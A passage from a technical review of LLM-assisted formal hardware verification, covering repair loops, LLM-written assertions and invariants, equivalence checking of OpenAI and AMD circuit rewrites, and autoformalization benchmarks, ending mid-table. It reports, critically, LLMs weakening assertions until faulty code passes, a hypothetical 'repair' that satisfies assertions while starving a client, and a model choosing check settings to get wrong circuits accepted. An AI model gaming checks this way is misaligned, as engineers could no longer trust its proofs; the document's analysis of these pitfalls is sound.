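Two designs, the 16-bit adder and the matching subtractor, exceed 1,000 lines, but the LLM never writes that much at once. The adder's top module has only 46 lines, and its 100% success rate applies only when the modules below it are finished. Li and colleagues calculate the rate for a whole design by multiplying the rates of its parts. The adder's two main parts succeeded in 85% and 95% of runs, so the rate for the whole adder is at most 81%. A failed run wastes time but doesn't deliver a wrong circuit, so the user can try again.

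Dividing the work made the large designs possible. For comparison, the team gave the LLM the whole C program as plain text, with the same checker and a similar number of repairs in total. This took fewer repairs on a small rounding circuit, but never produced a correct 16-bit adder.

The team also tested whether counterexamples help more than simply retrying, a question *Natural Synthesis* left open. On one HiFloat8 module, 19 of 20 runs succeeded with counterexamples and 11 of 20 without them. The difference is clear, but it comes from a single module.

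The generated circuits were larger and slower than engineers' versions. The HiFloat8 multiplier took 37% more area and had an 85% longer delay, while the 16-bit multiplier took 21% more area and had a 42% longer delay. These are serious drawbacks for a chip company. Li and colleagues present the proved circuit as a baseline for engineers to optimise.

These designs are also small enough to check by exhaustive simulation, so a proof is partly a convenience. A HiFloat8 multiplier has 65,536 possible input pairs, and a simulator testing a million pairs per second could try them all in a fraction of a second. Testing every pair of 16-bit operands would take about 72 minutes. Exhaustive simulation would be impractical for 32-bit operands, but the benchmark has no complete design that uses them.

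The method needs a correct reference model, and the team had to write the ones for HiFloat8 by hand. The Pentium's faulty division circuit would have passed a check against a C program with the same faulty table. A C function also suits arithmetic better than control logic such as an arbiter, which runs continuously and so has no final result to compare. The team left control logic for later.

### Proofs of properties that an LLM wrote

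When there is no reference model, the LLM can also write the properties to be proved. In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, GPT-4o derives them from an English description, and free tools try to prove them by k-induction. If the proof fails, the LLM receives an analysis of the counterexample and edits the circuit, but it may not change the properties. The experiment used six small modules, each with one inserted bug, and allowed ten rounds of repair.

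The pipeline repaired only one module, an arithmetic unit that computed "and" where it should have computed "or". All five runs succeeded, each in about 16 seconds. The unit has no registers, so the runs didn't test how well the loop handles behaviour over time.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well repair the serial transmitter and the queue that defeated it. But two of the other failures had little to do with coding skill:

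- **The counter.** The repair was correct, and the tools proved every assertion. The pipeline also requires that the situations in its properties can really occur, to exclude vacuous passes, in which a property holds only because its situation never arises. An 8-bit counter needs about 256 cycles to reach its highest value. The search stopped earlier, so the pipeline rejected a good design.
- **The arbiter.** The description said that clients take turns, but the module had no registers. The LLM wrote fairness properties that no circuit without memory can satisfy, so no repair could have succeeded.

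Yosys caused a worse problem during development. Engineers can keep assertions in a separate module and attach it to the design with a `bind` statement. The version of Yosys in the pipeline dropped the attached module, so the solver had nothing to check and passed a design with a known bug. Placing the assertions inside the design fixed this. Anyone who builds such a loop should insert a bug on purpose and confirm that the proof fails.

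### Whether a wrong repair can pass

Das, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, tested bug repair on six modules of BRISC-V, an open-source processor. The modules have 171 to 381 lines each and mostly control the caches and their connection to the bus. GPT-5.5 first tried to repair each bug from the code alone, and JasperGold checked every patch. If any assertion still failed, GPT-5.5 received the failing assertions and tried again.

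GPT-5.5 repaired 28 of 59 single-line bugs from the code alone and 30 more with the assertions, for a total of 98%. It repaired every bug when the smallest module contained two to four at a time. In two larger modules with eight bugs each, it repaired 15 of 16, which is the 93% that the study reports for multi-line bugs.

A repair counts as correct here if all the assertions pass. These proofs cover every run, but only for the behaviour that the assertions describe. Each module had between 24 and 76 assertions, and their formal coverage ranged from 89% to 98%. Even full coverage wouldn't exclude a wrong repair, because part of this measure checks only whether the code can affect an assertion, not whether the assertion would fail for every wrong value.

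Suppose the two-client arbiter has these assertions:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) !(g1 && g2));
assert property (@(posedge clk) r1 |-> g1);
```

The second assertion requires a grant for client 1 whenever it requests the bus. If `& ~r1` is missing from the code for `g2`, the first assertion fails. An LLM could "repair" this with `assign g2 = 0;`. Both assertions then pass, and both grant signals appear in them, but client 2 never gets the bus.

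Das and colleagues don't report how many of their repairs were wrong in this way. Every test bug had to violate at least one assertion, so the success rates exclude bugs that the assertions can't detect. The team had the original modules and could have checked each repair for equivalence against them, which would have shown whether it restored the old behaviour.

Yu and Zhang (2026) did measure wrong repairs, in *FormalFixer*. Their system can change the assertions as well as the RTL, since either may contain the bug. On a benchmark of 875 cases, 5% to 12%, depending on the model and set-up, ended with a repair that passed the formal check but failed stricter validation. In some cases the LLM had weakened an assertion until it fitted the faulty code. The processor study kept its assertions fixed, which rules out this failure, so its rate of wrong repairs may be lower.

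Adding independent checks reduces the number of accepted repairs. Hossain and colleagues report that a testbench alone accepts 3.9 times more repairs than their full set of checks. Not all of the extra repairs are functionally wrong, because the full set also checks security and doesn't accept a repair if a required check can't run.

### Invariants from an LLM

When induction fails on a true property, an engineer usually has to find the missing invariant. *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) uses LLMs to find it instead. In one example, an arbiter lets two clients take turns using a bus. If client 1 has the bus and client 2 is requesting it, client 2 must have it in the next cycle. This is true, but induction fails because the solver starts from a state in which both clients have the bus and are requesting it, and the circuit then takes it away from both. The LLMs proposed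 the missing fact, or lemma, that both clients never have the bus at the same time, and the proof succeeds once this is added.

A separate program tests the proposed lemmas with a model checker and discards any for which it finds a counterexample within 30 cycles. It then searches the remaining lemmas for a set that passes induction together with the property.

A wrong lemma can't lead to a false proof, because it has to pass induction too. Suppose an LLM proposes c ≤ 4 for the counter that runs from 0 to 5. The lemma holds at the start, but 4 leads to 5, so the second check fails. Induction rejects any lemma that is false in a state the circuit can reach. If the lemma holds at the start, it must change from true to false at some step on the way to that state, and the second check fails there. The wrong proposal therefore only wastes time. If the tool assumed the lemma without proving it,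 it could "prove" the false claim that the counter never reaches 5.

In its better set-up, GPT-5 solved 68 of the 94 tasks, even though 27% of its 1,053 lemmas were incorrect. Together, four LLMs, each in two set-ups, solved 82 of the 94 tasks, or 87%. For 17 of those 82, the pool of examples for the prompts already contained the answer. Excluding these 17 tasks, the LLMs solved 65 of 77, or 84%.

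Peled and colleagues chose true properties that simple induction can't prove. Stronger algorithms such as IC3, which finds invariants by itself, might prove some of them without an LLM. Half of the tasks come from short C loops, so the results don't show how well the method works on industrial designs. Zheng and colleagues describe a related system, CIII, that combines LLM-proposed invariants with IC3 and k-induction. It has verified several RISC-V processors.

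In early experiments, Peled's team found that giving the LLMs counterexamples to wrong lemmas made them perform worse, possibly because the messages became too long. FormalRTL shortens its counterexamples first. Without this step, its success rate on the one module tested fell from 95% to 90%. The difference is one run out of 20, so it is weak evidence that length was the problem.

### When the proof doesn't finish

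In two of the 12 unsolved tasks, the LLMs proposed lemmas that would have worked, but the checker ran out of time. A timeout is neither a proof nor a refutation, and it gives a repair loop no counterexample to work from.

Some tools have treated a timeout as success. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RTLREX* that an earlier program, WolFEx, reported two circuits as equivalent if its checker found no difference within the time limit. RTLREX, which uses an LLM to recover readable RTL from gates, reports these cases as "unknown".

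Multipliers are a common cause of timeouts. A multiplier adds many partial products, and two designs can add them in different orders, which leaves them with few internal signals in common. A solver that works bit by bit then can't break the comparison into easy steps, and the effort rises steeply with the width of the numbers. FormalRTL's 16-bit format requires multiplying two 11-bit numbers, while the usual 64-bit format requires multiplying two 53-bit numbers, so success with the 16-bit format is weak evidence of success with the 64-bit one.

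Algebra can help where bit-by-bit reasoning fails. A half adder, the simplest building block of addition, takes two bits a and b and produces a sum bit s and a carry bit c. With each bit treated as the number 0 or 1:

```
s = a + b − 2ab
c = ab
s + 2c = a + b
```

The products cancel, and a checker can replace the gates with a plain addition. Repeating this through a multiplier can reduce thousands of gates to one formula, which the checker then compares with the RTL. Tang and colleagues tested RTLREX on 30 arithmetic circuits and proved all of them. Their standard procedure proved 18, and the other 12 needed further proofs with their own limits. Some of the further proofs combined algebra with SAT solving on separate parts of the circuit.

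With smaller proofs, a failure also affects less of the design. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) rewrites a netlist piece by piece and keeps the original gates wherever a rewrite fails its proof, so the result is less compact but still correct. A newly written circuit has no original gates to keep, so its unproved parts need a different design, a better proof or an engineer's judgement.

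## Rewriting existing circuits for AMD and OpenAI chips

When an LLM only has to make a working circuit smaller or faster, the existing circuit can serve as the specification, because it already determines the right output for every input. Nobody needs to write assertions or a C program first. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (18 November 2026) describes how OpenAI's models have rewritten circuits this way for OpenAI's own chip and for AMD's.

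### Smaller arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, is designed to run trained language models. The team took nine months to go from initial design to tapeout, when a design is sent to the factory, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

The LLMs redesigned circuits in the vector unit, which adds, multiplies and converts floating-point numbers, and the matrix unit, which computes sums of many products at low precision. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), reports that the LLMs tried different logic for the same function, let several operations share hardware, and moved work between pipeline stages (steps of a calculation separated by registers). They also reduced the amount of data that the registers hold between stages.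 Logic synthesis can simplify the gates between two sets of registers, but it has much less freedom to reorganise a calculation once the RTL has fixed where the registers go.

One rewritten multiplier took up about 15% less area after synthesis and needed one clock cycle instead of two. A rewritten adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the changes reduced overall gate area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. These figures appear in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). The work began in early 2025 with either GPT-4o (according to Ifeng) or o3-mini (according to Leiphone), both far weaker than current models.

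OpenAI says that tests of the finished chips confirmed the improvements. Working silicon is good evidence that the new circuits function, but the percentage savings remain estimates because OpenAI replaced the older versions before manufacture. By August the chip was running three open models, the largest with a trillion parameters, which tests the arithmetic on far more inputs than any simulation could. However, a language model can tolerate slightly wrong numbers, so a multiplier that occasionally gets its lowest bit wrong might go unnoticed. The Pentium's division fault was discovered only because a mathematician needed exact results.

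### When the timing changes too

A simple comparison of the two multipliers would fail even if the new one were perfect, because its results arrive a cycle early. In simplified form, the two versions are:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin    // old: two cycles
  a1 <= a;
  b1 <= b;
  y_old <= a1 * b1;
end

always @(posedge clk)          // new: one cycle
  y_new <= a * b;
```

The property to prove is that the old output always equals the new output from one cycle earlier:

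```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) ##2 y_old == $past(y_new));
```

Here `##2` skips the first two cycles, before the old multiplier has a result, and `$past` returns the value from the previous cycle. A proof shows that the products agree for all inputs, but not that the rest of the chip works with the new timing. If the surrounding logic still waits two cycles before it reads the output, it gets the product of the next pair of numbers. Engineers also have to change that logic, and then check a larger block that contains both the logic and the multiplier.

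Pauses can cause errors that are harder to find. Leiphone gives the example of a unit whose receiver isn't always ready, so the unit has to hold a result until the receiver takes it. If an LLM removes a register between two stages, the unit may still pass every test in which data flows steadily. But if results also waited in that register, the unit could overwrite a result, lose it or deliver it twice when a new input arrives during a pause.

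If a rewrite leaves every register where it was, a checker can compare the logic between registers piece by piece. If the rewrite moves registers or changes the form in which they store data, the checker has to relate the states of the two circuits, starting from reset, and prove that the outputs match for every permitted sequence of inputs. This is called sequential equivalence checking, and it is considerably harder, partly because it often needs the kind of invariants that induction depends on.

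Rounding can also make a faster circuit give different results from the original. Leiphone describes a circuit that adds up 16 products of 8-bit integers. In a chain of 15 adders, each one waits for the one before it, whereas a tree adds pairs in parallel and finishes in four levels. With integers, both give the same sum. Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so the order matters. With three significant decimal digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The tree would therefore pass an exact equivalence check for integers but fail it for floating-point numbers. A team that wants the faster circuit anyway has to decide how large an error to accept and add that limit to the specification, which until then was just the old circuit.

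### Changes to AMD's designs

In the AMD work, the LLMs rewrote the SystemVerilog for important blocks of the company's flagship graphics processor (GPU). Tools from Synopsys, a large vendor of chip-design software, then checked that each change preserved the block's behaviour and measured its power, performance and area. Ifeng reports gains of up to 14% in these measures in less than five months, which OpenAI compares to about a year of normal progress. AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it recently sent for manufacture, and others in the production files for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in blocks of its next flagship CPU.

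"Preserved" could refer to several different checks. Leiphone points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed which equivalence checks it used or how it related the states of the old and new versions. It is therefore unclear how many of the changes have a complete proof and how many rely on a bounded search or simulation. OpenAI also hasn't explained how AMD tested the new blocks inside the whole GPU, where timing mistakes between blocks would show up. The 14% is a maximum for individual blocks, with no breakdown into power, speed and area, and there are no published measurements from finished AMD chips that contain the changes.

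AMD's decision to manufacture the rewritten blocks is still meaningful evidence that they are correct, because errors in silicon are expensive to fix and AMD presumably put the blocks through its usual verification first. AMD's engineers had also refined the original blocks for years, which makes them well-tested specifications. Jalapeño was a new chip, so its original circuits had no such history.

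In September, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate chip-design tools itself. It is meant to read reports on timing, area and verification and then propose the next version of a circuit.

This will make it more important who controls the settings of each check. An equivalence check can assume that certain inputs never occur or ignore certain outputs, often for good reasons. But a model that both rewrites the circuit and chooses these settings could get a wrong circuit accepted, much as the LLMs that Yu and Zhang tested sometimes weakened an assertion until it fitted faulty code. It would be safer for engineers to choose the settings in advance.

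### Processors that should not behave the same

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In one task, the models had to increase the throughput of the existing RTL. In the other, they had to design the processor from a written specification and an interface template.

A design scored zero if it failed a functional check or used more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise, the score combined instructions completed per cycle, measured on programs the models hadn't seen, with a clock frequency estimated by Yosys. There were 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on the optimisation task for both processors, and on PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra.

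All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from the specification than when they improved an existing one. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. Starting from scratch allows a better pipeline, but Ifeng notes that the new designs could omit performance counters and some extra instructions, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean better products. An equivalence check against the original would have rejected any design with these omissions.

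A check that the new processor matches the old one cycle by cycle would have rejected the successful optimisations too, because a processor that completes more instructions per cycle must do different work in each cycle. Each instruction must still have the effect on registers and memory that the RISC-V standard defines.

An AI agent designed VerCore, a RISC-V processor from the company Verkor (2026), from scratch in 12 hours, using a 219-word brief. Such a short brief can be enough because the RISC-V standard already specifies what every instruction does. Verkor checked the design by simulation against Spike, a reference program that runs RISC-V instructions on an ordinary computer. In such a comparison, both run the same program, and any difference in the results points to a bug.

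Comparing a processor with Spike only covers the programs that somebody runs. Suppose the processor starts each instruction before the previous one has finished, and uses an outdated register value if a read from memory takes unusually long. It will agree with Spike until a test combines a slow read with an instruction that needs the result. The AMD rewrites had a reference for every signal in every cycle, which a checker can use for a proof if the rewrite keeps the same timing or changes it in a known way.

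### Recording current behaviour as assertions

Many edits fall between a pure optimisation and a new design. Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI mess my RTL?*, propose taking a "snapshot" of a module before an LLM edits it. The snapshot is a set of assertions that a formal tool has proved about the current version and tries to prove again after each edit. Their program, SVApshot, creates it as follows:

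1. An LLM reads the module and writes assertions about it.
2. The program corrects syntax errors and asks for more assertions until the LLM offers only duplicates. To recognise duplicates, it converts each assertion to conjunctive normal form, in which `a → b` and `¬a ∨ b` look the same.
3. JasperGold tries to prove each assertion.
4. When an assertion fails, the LLM gets up to five attempts to correct it.

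The method assumes that the circuit is right, so it uses a counterexample to change the assertion, whereas a repair loop such as FormalRTL uses one to change the circuit.

The team tried this on 14 modules of up to 419 lines, some from company projects and some from Sargantana, an open-source processor. A snapshot took about an hour and cost €0.50 on average. The main measure was checker coverage, roughly the share of the design that the proved assertions examine. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, it averaged 75%, but with large differences between modules:

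| Module | Assertions proved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | 35 of 46 | 100% |
| Multiplier | 81 of 115 | 98.9% |
| Counter of 1 bits | 3 of 59 | 93.9% |
| Page-table walker | 96 of 107 | 52.8% |
| Branch unit | 12 of 14 | 42.0% |
| Address-translation cache | 37 of 43 | 39.3% |

The assertions covered arithmetic better than control logic. In the last three modules, an LLM could break about half of the design or more without causing any assertion to fail. Even high coverage can be misleading, since the bit counter reached 93.9% with only three proved assertions. Assertions with full coverage could still miss a bug that an edit introduces, for the same reason that full coverage couldn't rule out wrong repairs to the BRISC-V modules. Homs and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in assuming that such assertions would catch any bug.

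Some of the failed assertions were reasonable but needed an assumption about the inputs. One assertion about the processor's scoreboard, which tracks instructions in progress, held only if the signal that cancels instructions stayed at 0. The program leaves adding such assumptions to an engineer, since a wrong one could hide a bug.

Only two experiments tested whether a snapshot catches bugs. In the first, the team changed the scoreboard so that a 64-bit multiplication set the wrong bit, and an assertion failed as it should. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 reorganised an arbiter that decides which of two units may look up a memory address. When the arbiter is idle and only one particular unit has a request, it should pass that request on immediately. The new version did so only after moving to its next state, and an assertion from the snapshot caught the error. This is a realistic mistake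 in an ordinary rewrite, but one example is little evidence of how many other mistakes a snapshot would miss.

An equivalence check would also have found the arbiter's error, and it would have covered all the other behaviour. For a rewrite that should change nothing, it is the stronger method whenever the proof finishes. A snapshot has the advantage of being made of separate assertions, so a failure identifies the behaviour that changed, and when an engineer changes one function on purpose, the assertions about the others still apply. Assertions about internal signals are more fragile. The one that caught the arbiter's error refers to a register by name, so a correct rewrite that renamed the register would break it.

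Both methods also preserve existing bugs. Homs and colleagues acknowledge that SVApshot doesn't verify the original module. For the fixed-priority arbiter that starves client 2, a snapshot could include this assertion:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) r1 && r2 |-> g1 && !g2);
```

The assertion holds in every run, so the tool would prove and keep it. If an LLM later fixed the circuit by making the clients take turns, the assertion would fail and the fix would look like a new bug. An engineer would have to recognise that the old behaviour was wrong.

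### Adding a third client

New features are beyond the reach of the old version altogether. Suppose an LLM extends the fixed-priority arbiter to three clients:

```verilog
assign g1 = r1;
assign g2 = r2 & ~r1;
assign g3 = r3 & ~r2;
```

The old circuit has no r3 or g3, so it doesn't specify when client 3 should get the bus. An engineer can hold r3 at 0 and prove that g1 and g2 behave as before. This proof succeeds, and it is useful because it shows that the addition changes nothing for clients 1 and 2 when client 3 isn't requesting the bus. But the last line lacks `& ~r1`, so when clients 1 and 3 request the bus together, both get it. The proof misses this because it holds r3 at 0, and a snapshot of the old arbiter would miss it too, since none of its assertions include g3. Someone has to write a new requirement that no two of the three grants are ever 1 at once.

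## Turning a description in words into a formal specification

Designers usually write a new requirement, such as the three-client arbiter's rule against double grants, in English first. English descriptions leave out details that a circuit design must specify. A request for a divider may not mention division by zero, and *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) found VerilogEval tasks whose descriptions omit the initial register values that their testbenches require. An LLM can translate the description into formulas, a task known as autoformalization. A model checker can then check a design against those formulas, but its proof applies to the LLM's version of the requirement, which may differ from what the designer meant.

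### Formulas for 57 descriptions

*Natural Synthesis*, whose repair loop beat the synthesis tools on competition problems, also tested this translation. The team took its 57 families of problems, each at the largest size in the competition set, and wrote an English description of every one by hand. It named the dataset NATURAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro received each description together with the grammar of TLSF and had three attempts to produce valid syntax. Spot then checked whether the result was equivalent to the true specification, meaning that both allow exactly the same runs. These are averages over three runs:

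| Outcome | Specifications, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| No valid syntax after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Proved equivalent to the true specification | 9.3 |
| Proved different from it | 8.7 |
| Check ran out of time or memory | 26.3 |

The syntax failures are the least dangerous, because a parser rejects them before anyone relies on them. Because some checks did not finish, the success rate is uncertain. Gemini formalized between 9.3 and 35.6 of the descriptions correctly, or 16% to 62%. Spot settled 18 cases and found about half of them equivalent, but this share may overstate the overall success rate, since specifications that are easy to compare are probably also easy to write.

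"Proved different" doesn't always mean wrong. Suppose the description is "every request by client 1 leads to a grant". An LLM could write either of these:

```
G (r1 → F g1)       a grant in the same cycle counts
G (r1 → X F g1)     the grant must come in a later cycle
```

The formulas aren't equivalent. If a circuit receives only one request, grants it at once and never issues another grant, it satisfies only the first formula. Every circuit that satisfies the second also satisfies the first, so if the designer meant the first and the LLM wrote the second, the circuit would still be acceptable. The opposite mistake is worse, since a proof could then succeed for a circuit that the designer would reject. *Natural Synthesis* doesn't break down the 8.7 into stricter, looser and simply wrong specifications.

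The descriptions in NATURAL are also unusually precise. The team wrote them from existing formulas. For example, the description of the completion detector requires the output to be "enabled in the current or a future cycle", which is the "eventually" operator in words. Few designers write like that, so results for ordinary descriptions would probably be worse.

### Correct circuits and misleading proofs

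Gemini then produced circuits in two ways, once through its own formal specification and once directly from the description. A model checker tested each circuit against both the true specification and the one Gemini had written:

| Starting point | Satisfies the true specification | Satisfies Gemini's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's formal specification | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| The description alone | 31.7 | 30.7 |

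The formal step didn't help Gemini design circuits. The difference of 1.7 is small for three runs, so it's weak evidence that the step did harm. Gemini solved 38.3 of the same problems when it got the true formulas, roughly seven or eight more than when it started from English.

Thirty circuits were right, but Spot could confirm only 9.3 specifications. Unfinished checks could account for most of the gap. A circuit also needs only one acceptable way to behave, whereas an equivalent specification has to allow all the acceptable ways and no others. Gemini also often worked around its own syntax errors. The team had it design from its first attempt at a specification, valid or not, because repairing the syntax sometimes changed the meaning. The model checker used the repaired version.

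An engineer with a new design would have only the results in the right-hand column. Of the 33.7 circuits that satisfied Gemini's specification, 25.7 also satisfied the true one. The other 8.0, almost a quarter, had valid proofs but may still have been wrong. Some of them may be correct circuits for which the second check ran out of time, so at most about a quarter of the proofs were misleading.

### Assertions that pass for the wrong reason

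Research on LLM-written properties for hardware has concentrated on SystemVerilog assertions rather than complete temporal-logic specifications. A useful assertion has to name the right signals, specify the timing to the exact cycle and express the intended requirement. A proof confirms only that the assertion holds on the circuit, and the assertion may be so weak that it would hold on an incorrect circuit too.

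Suppose the description of the two-client arbiter asks the clients to take turns, and an LLM writes:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) r1 && r2 && g2 |-> ##1 g1);
```

If both clients request the bus and client 2 gets it, client 1 must get it in the next cycle. The fixed-priority arbiter passes, although it never takes turns. Client 2 never gets the bus while client 1 wants it, so the situation on the left of the arrow can't occur. This is a vacuous pass. An engineer can detect it by asking the tool for a run in which the situation does occur:

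```verilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) r1 && r2 && g2);
```

The tool finds none. The assertion itself is reasonable here, and its vacuous pass is a clue that client 2 can starve.

*Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA*, by Qayyum, Ul Ain and colleagues in Bremen, lists two further causes. An assumption can exclude the behaviour that needs checking. If someone assumes that r1 and r2 are never both 1, the arbiter without `& ~r1` passes the check for mutual exclusion. Part of an assertion can also have no effect, as in `r1 |-> (g1 || !g1)`, which always holds. Their framework accepts, repairs or rejects each assertion. After a successful proof it checks for vacuity, and after a failed one it examines the counterexample to decide whether the assertion or the circuit is more likely at fault. They tried it on LLM-written assertions for two modules of OpenTitan,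 an open-source security chip, and found that assertion quality varied substantially between them.

Before their repair experiments, Das and colleagues looked at generated assertions for OpenTitan. Most passed or failed without any pattern, so the team used hand-written assertions instead.

### How good the assertions are

FVEval, an early benchmark, has 571 cases, according to Zheng and colleagues. In 379 of them the LLM translates a description of a single property, and in the other 192 it writes assertions for a given circuit. The circuits were hard for small models. *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*, a survey by Liu, Lu and colleagues, reports that specially trained models reached 21.7% on the state-machine circuits with ten attempts, while the same models scored zero without the training.

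FVEval gives the LLM the property to translate, but real specifications are long documents, and the LLM first has to find the properties in them. AssertionForge builds a graph that links concepts in the document to signals in the RTL, then gives the LLM the relevant parts. This helps with signal names, but an error in the RTL can carry over into the assertions. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (Müller, Liu and Drechsler, 2026) re-ran AssertionForge with Claude Sonnet 5 on 20 designs, and only 19.0% of its assertions could be proved on the correct circuits.

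The most thorough scores come from Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*. Their benchmark has 83 open-source designs with an average of 2,888 lines. Six LLMs wrote assertions from the specification alone, and JasperGold tried to prove them on the correct design. The team then planted 20 bugs in each design, one at a time, and counted how many made a proved assertion fail. The three strongest models' averages for a single run were:

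| Model | Valid syntax | Assertions proved, per design | Cone coverage | Proof coverage | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 21 of 38 | 66% | 23% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 22 of 30 | 62% | 22% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 13 of 20 | 62% | 20% | 9.8% |

Merging the assertions from three runs raised the best share of bugs caught to 18.5%. Even these results overstate how well the LLMs would do at the start of a project, because the team used the correct design, which nobody would have yet, to discard assertions it couldn't prove. It discarded 17 of Claude's 38 this way.

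These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The quality of the specification document also affects the results. For a circuit that computes sines and cosines, cone coverage fell from 76% to 37% when the original PDF replaced the benchmark's tidied specification.

### Coverage and planted bugs

Cone coverage is the share of the design that could affect the signals in an assertion. Proof coverage is the smaller share that the proof needs. In the fixed-priority arbiter, the rule that g1 and g2 are never both 1 has the whole circuit in its cone, because g1 depends on r1 and g2 depends on both requests. The proof needs only two facts, that g1 can be 1 only when r1 is 1 and that g2 can be 1 only when r1 is 0. It doesn't use client 2's request, r2, so the rule would still hold if the circuit ignored r2.

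Mutation testing exposes such gaps by planting bugs in the code. For example, changing the second line to `assign g2 = ~r1` lets client 2 get the bus without requesting it, but the rule still passes. This suggests that the specification is missing an assertion, `g2 |-> r2`.

Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, turned this into a loop. GPT-5.4 wrote the assertions, and a program planted 20 bugs per round and calculated

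```
kill rate = mutants caught / (all mutants − invalid mutants)
```

An invalid mutant is an edit that no longer describes meaningful hardware. If the detection rate was below 85%, the LLM received the surviving mutants and strengthened its assertions. Six of seven designs ended with rates between 90% and 100%. The seventh, a memory controller, stopped at 36.8% after four rounds, because many of the edits changed timing settings whose effects didn't appear within the cycles the proof explored. No assertion could have caught those edits, so a low rate doesn't always mean the assertions are weak.

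These results are higher than the 11.7% in *AssertLLM2* because Krishnamurthy and colleagues let the LLM read the circuit and told it which bugs it had missed. Their high scores show that the assertions closely describe the existing circuit, not necessarily what the designer wanted. Like SVApshot's snapshots, such assertions can preserve existing bugs.

Both measures also miss features that the circuit lacks, since there is no code to cover or change. *Iterative LLM-Based Assertion Generation Using Syntax-Semantic Representations for Functional Coverage-Guided Verification* (2026) presents CoverAssert, which instead measures coverage against the description. It matches groups of assertions to passages of the text and prompts the LLM to write assertions for any passage that has none. This can catch a forgotten requirement, though an assertion can match a passage and still get its meaning wrong.

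### Scenarios in controlled English

Another approach is to make the description itself less ambiguous. Müller and colleagues use Gherkin, a restricted form of English in which software teams describe behaviour as scenarios. Ordinary Gherkin scenarios often come with a table of example values, which is enough for tests but not for proofs. Their version, FV Gherkin, bans these tables and requires each result to be a constant or a formula over the inputs. In simplified form, the scenario for addition in an arithmetic unit is:

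```
Given  reset is low, the operands are A and B, and the opcode is 0000
When   the clock rises
Then   result is A + B
And    zero is 1 if A + B = 0, and 0 otherwise
```

One LLM agent writes the scenarios from the original requirements. A second turns the scenarios into Verilog, and a third turns them into assertions for JasperGold to check. All three agents use Claude Sonnet 5.

The headline result is a 2.48-fold gain in functional correctness, but the comparison is with CodeV, an older model specialised in Verilog:

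| Method | VerilogEval (156) | ChipBench (45) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 56 | 6 |
| MAGE with Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 14 |
| VerilogCoder | 141 | – |
| FV Gherkin | 139 | 14 |

VerilogCoder did slightly better on VerilogEval, and MAGE tied on ChipBench even though its run produced errors on 21 of the 45 problems. The table has no row for Claude Sonnet 5 working from the plain descriptions, so we can't tell whether the scenarios helped. In Li's tests, a single call to Gemini 4 Argon solved nearly all of the VerilogEval problems.

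The results for assertions are more encouraging but mixed. On 23 of the *AssertLLM2* designs, the scenarios raised JasperGold's overall measure of formal coverage from 15.5% to 39.5% with the same LLM, but the share of assertions that JasperGold could prove fell from 67.8% to 43.1%. Müller and colleagues didn't plant bugs, so the effect on bug detection is unknown.

Their published example shows how a clear scenario can still lead to a wrong assertion. The main part of the assertion for addition is:

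```verilog
(opcode == 4'b0000) |-> ##1 (result == (a + b))
```

The arithmetic unit stores its result in a register, so the sum appears one cycle after the operands. But the assertion uses the values of `a` and `b` from that later cycle. If the operands are 2 and 3 in one cycle and 4 and 4 in the next, a correct circuit outputs 5, but the assertion compares it with 8. The assertion should compare the result with `$past(a) + $past(b)`. Mistakes like this could be one reason more than half of the assertions had no proof.

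### Properties as extra instructions

Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, use assertions to fill in the description before the LLM writes any code. Their method, Layered Formal Guidance, has three layers:

1. The LLM derives assertions from the description, translates them back into English and adds them to the prompt. For a divider, these include a remainder smaller than the divisor and a quotient of 0 when the dividend is smaller than the divisor.
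2. The LLM writes the circuit, and a model checker tests it against the assertions.
3. If an assertion fails, the LLM studies the counterexample and decides whether to change the circuit, the description or the assertion.

The team generated ten circuits for each of five hard RTLLM tasks and compared their outputs in simulation to see how much the original descriptions left open. Each description led to between four and nine different behaviours, and at most six of the ten circuits passed the official tests. Adding the requirements reduced the number of behaviours to between one and three. After one round of counterexamples, all ten circuits for each task behaved the same way and passed.

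Larger tests used parts of a floating-point unit, parts of an open-source processor called OR1200, and a set of tasks from the CVDP benchmark. These are GPT-5.4's pass@1 scores, judged by reference designs and tests that the LLM didn't write:

| Method | Floating-point unit (9 tasks) | OR1200 (38 tasks) | CVDP (76 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 12.2% | 31.6% | 56.9% |
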